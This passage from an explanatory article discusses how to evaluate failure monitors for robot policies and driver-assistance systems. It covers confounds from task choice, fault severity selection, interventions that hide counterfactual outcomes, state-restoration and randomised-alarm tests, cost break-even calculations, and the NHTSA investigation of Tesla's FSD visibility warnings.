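Researchers also affect the results through their choice of tasks and success criteria. A monitor test needs both successes and failures, so they tend to choose tasks of medium difficulty. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues picked nine household tasks on which the policy succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The FIPER researchers found that their robot rarely stacked three blocks, so they counted a run as successful if the robot placed one.

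These sensible choices can reduce the false association between tasks. If nine tasks had failure rates spread evenly from 30% to 70%, a monitor that recognised only the task would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.65. With rates from 5% to 95%, its AUROC would be about 0.83. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues remove this effect altogether by setting a separate threshold for each task and averaging the results over tasks.

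But their three other tasks mix conditions. In each, they combined 50 undisturbed runs with 300 in which they moved the robot's gripper, and in two tasks the object as well, by one of six distances. They set the thresholds using only undisturbed successes. If larger displacements cause more failures, a score that only measured displacement could predict failures well. Results for each distance would show whether the monitor can also predict which runs will fail among those with the same displacement.

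Precision measured on tasks of medium difficulty also overstates what an operator would see on tasks that the robot nearly always completes.

### Choosing fault severities without seeing the scores

Researchers who inject faults choose how severe to make them. Suppose a new detector outperforms other detectors when sensor noise is moderate, but not when it is weak or strong. If a researcher saw those results and then chose moderate noise for the main test, perhaps believing it was the most realistic setting, the new detector would look better than it is.

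Mittag and colleagues guarded against this in their study of ACTI by setting the severities before testing any detector:

1. They ran a pilot policy with each fault at a range of severities, using twenty random starts.
2. They measured how much the fault changed the run, for example by how far the recorded states moved from those of a clean run with the same start.
3. They fitted a curve that could rise or stay level, but not fall, as severity increased. From this they chose five levels, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect.
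4. They excluded faults that didn't behave consistently, such as those whose effect shrank as severity increased, and recorded the reason.

Thirty-nine of the 54 combinations of task and fault passed. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require at least six faults per task but lowered the minimum to four when six proved impossible. They disclose this change, which they made before testing any detector.

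The main results use only the four faults that passed the selection rule in all six tasks: sensor noise, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck control. These four are fairly easy to detect. In the earlier spacecraft benchmark, the best detector for each fault had an average AUROC of 0.98 on these four and 0.89 across all nine. The two hardest faults in that benchmark, delayed readings and a change in dynamics that affected only one action, each failed the selection rule in four of the six tasks. The rule prevented the researchers from favouring one detector over another, but it may have made the test easier for all of them.

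The rule also measures how much a fault changes the run, not how often it makes the policy fail. A tester interested in crashes could keep the same procedure but set each fault's severity by how much it lowers the policy's success rate.

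## What do recorded runs miss once alarms trigger an intervention?

When an alarm makes a car brake or hands control to a person, the log records only what happened with the intervention, so it doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without help.

| | Safe with the intervention | Crash with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash without it** | Prevented crash | Crash either way |
| **Safe without it** | Safe either way | Crash caused by the intervention |

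If a car brakes after an alarm and finishes the lap, the run belongs in the left-hand column, but nobody can tell which row it belongs in, because a prevented crash and an unnecessary stop look the same in the log.

### How a good monitor can look useless

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would end in a crash if nobody intervened. A monitor flags 80 of these and 90 of the 900 safe runs. Engineers first test it in shadow mode, where alarms have no effect. They then connect it to a fallback that prevents 95% of the flagged crashes and causes no new ones.

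| | Shadow mode | Fallback connected |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 170 flagged runs | 80 (47%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| Crashes in the 830 other runs | 20 (2.4%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| Measured recall | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Measured false alarm rate | 90 of 900 (10%) | 166 of 976 (17%) |

The alarms cut crashes from 100 to 24, but in the second log they seem unrelated to crashes. If the fallback prevented 99% of flagged crashes, flagged runs would even look safer than unflagged runs.

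The crash rate in runs without an alarm stays correct, because the fallback does nothing in those runs. A tester who knew how well the fallback worked could also calculate how many runs with an alarm would have crashed without it. If it prevents 95% of those crashes, the four that remain are 5% of the original number, so there would have been 80. But a small error in that percentage changes the answer a lot, and a tester who believed it was 90% would get 40.

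Hospitals have the same problem with systems that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used records from a London hospital to compare two predictors of death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, which can be a sign of treatable bleeding, did no better than chance, while age did far better. Ellis and colleagues argue that treatment prevented many of the deaths that low haemoglobin would otherwise have predicted. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that haemoglobin would be a weak predictor even without treatment.

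### Human takeovers and harmful fallbacks

Recorded runs can also miss crashes in shadow mode if a safety driver is ready to take the wheel. In the example, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 runs that would crash without intervention, so its true recall is 80%. Suppose the driver takes over in 70 of those flagged runs, in 5 of the 20 unflagged ones, and needlessly in 100 safe runs without an alarm. The monitor flagged only 10 of the 25 crashes that still happen, so its recall appears to be 40%. Counting every takeover as a crash also gives 40% (80 of 200), because the 100 needless takeovers are then counted as crashes the monitor missed.

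The remaining crashes are also an unusual sample. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a supervisor has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. The failures left in the log are therefore mostly those the supervisor didn't predict. If a simulator can reproduce the moment of takeover, a tester can let the policy continue from there and see what would have happened.

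In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot picking up a cup needed human help at a rate of 0.10 when people chose when to step in, and 0.16 when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request. These takeover rates measure how much work each rule creates for people, but alone they don't show how many failures the extra requests prevented.

A harmful fallback distorts the log in the opposite direction, by making false alarms look correct. Suppose a monitor flags 170 of the 1,000 runs at random, and each alarm triggers an emergency stop so violent that half of the flagged runs crash. The log then shows crashes in 50% of flagged runs and 10% of the others. The monitor appears to predict crashes, although the emergency stops caused most of the crashes in flagged runs.

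### Alarms that change what the monitor sees

Li and colleagues tested their scores in shadow mode, calculating them at every planning step while the robot carried out its ordinary plan. All the scores therefore came from the same situations.

They also built a controller that carries out eight actions before replanning if the uncertainty score is low, four if it is moderate and one if it is high. With a threshold that about 10% of scores should exceed, 15.6% exceeded it in ordinary runs and 33.3% did when the controller chose when to replan. The share rose within every task, so a different mix of tasks can't explain the change.

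This can happen even if the robot is no more uncertain than before. Suppose a run contains 72 calm actions and 8 uncertain ones. If the robot replans every eight actions, the monitor records nine low scores and one high one, so 10% of the scores are high. If the robot replans after every uncertain action, the monitor records nine low scores and eight high ones, so 47% are high.

A conformal threshold calibrated on ordinary runs loses its guarantee once alarms change how the robot acts. Li and colleagues claim the guarantee only when the monitor takes readings on a schedule that doesn't depend on the score.

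### Restarting from the moment of the alarm

To see both outcomes of a run, a tester can use a simulator to repeat the same moment:

1. At the alarm, save the complete state, including positions, speeds and anything the policy has stored in memory.
2. Restore that state several times and let the policy continue, with slightly different random noise each time.
3. Restore it the same number of times and start the fallback.
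4. Compare the failure rates. Do this for false alarms as well as correct ones, because the fallback may ruin runs that were going well.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used this method with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs, of which 262 failed, and started 128,340 branches from saved states. To check that restoring a state worked, they replayed 3,000 saved states and found that the robot's joints moved exactly as before. In a stricter test, they found that restored runs with sensor noise didn't receive the right observations, so they fixed the error and repeated those branches.

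When Li and colleagues ran the same policy twice from the same 500 starts, 4% of the outcomes changed because of small differences in the computer's arithmetic. A tester should therefore run the version without the fallback twice to see how many outcomes change by chance.

Restoring an exact state is much harder in the real world. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a looser method, comparing human intervention with autonomous continuation under closely matched conditions. In simulation, a robot explored 7.7 square metres more after human help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). Matching needs no saved states, but it can mislead if people tend to step in when a situation looks easier to rescue for reasons the data don't record.

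### The last avoidable moment

An alarm can predict a crash perfectly and still come too late to help, as with the jumps into lava in CoinRun. The *last avoidable moment* is the latest time when an available response would probably prevent the failure.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimated this moment by branching from states saved every 8 or 10 steps in each failed run. They counted a state as recoverable if the chance of success from there was at least 50%. They started with four branches per state and used 16 when the estimated chance was close to 50%. To be cautious, they required about 10 of the 16 branches to succeed.

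In the tests, the robot either continued or followed a fixed recovery script, which made it pause, let go of anything it was holding, move its arm back and try again. For failures in altered scenes, the table gives the median last moment at which the failure could still be avoided, in runs of 220 steps.

| Policy | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14 of 66 failures, step 44 | 33 of 66 failures, step 64 |
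| π0.5 | 25 of 55 failures, step 90 | 25 of 55 failures, step 70 |

The last moment when a failure can be avoided therefore depends on the response as well as the situation. For OpenVLA-OFT, the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures and gave the monitor more time. For π0.5, it rescued no more runs and had to start earlier. In 32 of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, neither response had a 50% chance of success at any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm couldn't have led to a reliable rescue.

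A tester has to check states throughout the run, because the chance of recovery doesn't always fall steadily. In eight of 20 failures studied more closely, the script's chance of success clearly rose again later, perhaps because the robot had moved into a better position.

In more than half of the failures where both times existed, every real monitor in the study raised its alarm after the last moment when continuing could still have avoided failure. That moment often came early, so an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. One monitor trained on the policy's internal features ranked failures well, but its timing was no better than random.

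A different policy can also serve as the fallback. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions to recreate the situations that followed robots' mistakes, then let several policies try to finish the task. In one simulator, policies recovered from their own mistakes in 15% to 20% of attempts, while other policies recovered from the same situations in 58% to 70%. Some of this gap arises because the situations came from runs in which the original policy had failed. Even so, handing control to another policy may work better than letting the same one retry.

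A policy that performs well from normal starts may still be a poor fallback. One policy in the same study completed 99% of tasks from the usual starting position but only 48% after a mistake. Engineers should therefore test a fallback from the states where alarms occur.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) searches for a way back from a saved state and labels the state irreversible if no recovery routine works. The paper calls these labels a strict lower bound on irreversibility, but they seem to be an upper bound, because a search that misses a workable manoeuvre will label too many states irreversible. Any estimate of the last moment when a failure was avoidable may likewise be too early, since a better fallback might still have worked later.

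### Withheld alarms and random alarms

Without a simulator, a tester can recover the missing outcomes by withholding a random share of the alarms. In the example with 170 flagged runs, withholding 20% leaves 34 runs without the fallback, and about 16 of them crash (47%). Of the other 136, which get the fallback, about 3 crash (2.4%). The monitor's true precision is therefore 47%, and acting on its alarms lowers the crash rate in flagged runs by 45 percentage points.

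But this test would cause about 15 crashes that the fallback could have prevented. That may be acceptable for a robot that drops plastic cups, but not for a car with passengers. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) raises the same objection in medicine, where withholding a prediction that doctors have come to rely on may put patients at risk.

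The random choice should apply to the whole run. Otherwise the monitor may raise another alarm a second after a withheld one and trigger the fallback, so the run would no longer show what happens without intervention.

Randomised trials can also reveal harm that a prediction test would miss. Ellis and colleagues describe a trial in which automatic alerts for acute kidney injury changed how doctors treated patients but didn't improve outcomes overall. In non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the control group. This result comes from one subgroup, so it needs some caution, but it is a good reason not to assume that acting on a correct prediction must help.

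Withholding alarms shows whether the fallback helps in flagged runs, but a fallback such as slowing a car down might help in almost any run. To test whether the monitor flags the right runs, a tester can trigger the same fallback in randomly chosen runs, as often as the monitor does and at similar times. In the example, 170 random alarms would fall on about 17 of the 100 runs that would otherwise crash and prevent about 16 crashes. About 84 crashes would remain, compared with 24 when the monitor triggers the fallback.

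However, beating random alarms isn't enough to show that a monitor is useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the losses from acting on a monitor's alarms, acting on random alarms, and doing nothing. Real monitors clearly beat random alarms in 5 of 15 comparisons, but they never clearly beat doing nothing. A reversed version of one monitor also beat random alarms in all four of its tests. A fake monitor with access to the true outcomes beat doing nothing every time, so a useful monitor could pass the test.

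### When is stopping worth the cost?

In that comparison, an alarm stopped the robot and started the task again. Stopping a doomed run saves the time left until its limit, while a false alarm wastes a reset and requires another attempt. Acting on alarms breaks even when the false alarm rate is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × recall × saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm

Here p is the share of runs that fail without intervention. For OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, p was 0.137. The monitor counted how long the robot had gone without moving much. It caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. If one reset costs 1 unit and a typical successful run 0.1, each caught failure saved 0.09 and each false alarm cost 1.24:

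f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 0.01

To avoid increasing the number of resets per completed task, the monitor could raise false alarms in at most 1% of successful runs, but it raised them in 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.08 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). Even for a detector that caught every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3%.

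These figures don't apply to crashes, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. Suppose each failure also caused damage worth ten resets, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent the damage. The same calculation, allowing for the chance that a new attempt also fails, then gives a break-even rate of about 50%. A monitor that is a nuisance on a robot sorting bowls could therefore be well worth having on a car, where a failure can do much more damage.

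### Trials in which the robot acts on alarms

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested an alarm that makes a robot arm retrace its recent movements and try again. A small network trained on successful and failed runs predicts whether the current run will fail. They compared results with and without backtracking over 2,500 simulated runs per policy on ten long tasks, with the same time limit for both.

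| Policy | Success without retreats | Success with retreats |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% |

All three improvements were statistically significant, but Landeg and Tambe had chosen the settings using some of the same random seeds. On the other seeds, the gains were 7.2 and 7.4 percentage points for two of the policies and 0.7 for π0.5. The evidence is therefore strong for the first two and weaker for π0.5.

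Retreating helped less on shorter tasks, where the policies already did well. If F is the share of runs that fail without help and S the share that succeed, the change in the success rate is

cF − bS

where c is the fraction of failures that the retreat rescues and b is the fraction of successes that it ruins. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. Ruining just 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

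The choice of fallback could also determine whether intervening helped or hurt. With a lower alarm threshold, retreating a fixed 50 steps raised π0.5's success rate by 0.8 percentage points. At the same threshold, retreating for 50 to 150 steps, until the predicted risk fell, lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. Both intervals exclude zero. The longer retreats may have used too much of the time limit, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

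These comparisons measure the alarm and the retreat together. To separate them, a tester would also need retreats at random or regular times. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. Its monitor predicts what a robot's camera should see after each action and raises an alarm if the actual view differs too much. The policy then rewrites the rest of its current plan.

In simulated household tasks, replanning at regular intervals gave an average success rate of 27.6%, and replanning in response to alarms gave 31.5% with almost the same number of calls to the policy. The full system reached 36.1%, but it also has a better way of rewriting plans and a memory of earlier progress. The timing of the alarms therefore accounts for only 3.9 percentage points of the full system's 8.5-point gain over regular replanning.

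Liu and colleagues also compared the monitor with the policy's own uncertainty. In a quarter of the runs, the policy's uncertainty was low but the monitor's risk estimate was high. These runs contained 48% of all failures, and the repair rescued 31% of cases in this group. When only the policy's uncertainty was high, the repair rescued 11%. An alarm based on the policy's uncertainty alone would have missed many of the cases where intervention helped most.

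Real-robot experiments are usually much smaller. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a robot packing reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them, completing 35 of the 40 trials with no false recovery attempts. If each recovered failure would otherwise have ended a different trial, the robot would have completed 22 without the monitor. But some failures might have resolved without intervention, so measuring the real gain would require comparable trials with recovery switched off.

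### Warnings in Tesla's crash records

A US investigation of Tesla shows the uses and limits of crash records for evaluating a monitor already in use. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, includes software that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether the warning gives drivers enough time to respond.

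According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the regulator NHTSA is concerned that Tesla's FSD system failed to detect poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. These records are good evidence of a problem with lead time.

But investigators can't tell from nine crashes how often the system works. If it warns a driver in time and the driver avoids a crash, the crash records don't include the event. The same nine crashes could occur with a detector that gave timely warnings in 99% of dangerous situations or with one that almost never did. To estimate the system's recall, investigators would also need records of drives in which visibility was poor but nobody crashed, including the times of any warnings and takeovers.

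Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Running the new software on the recorded camera images could show when it would have raised an alarm, but not whether the driver would have looked up and braked in time.
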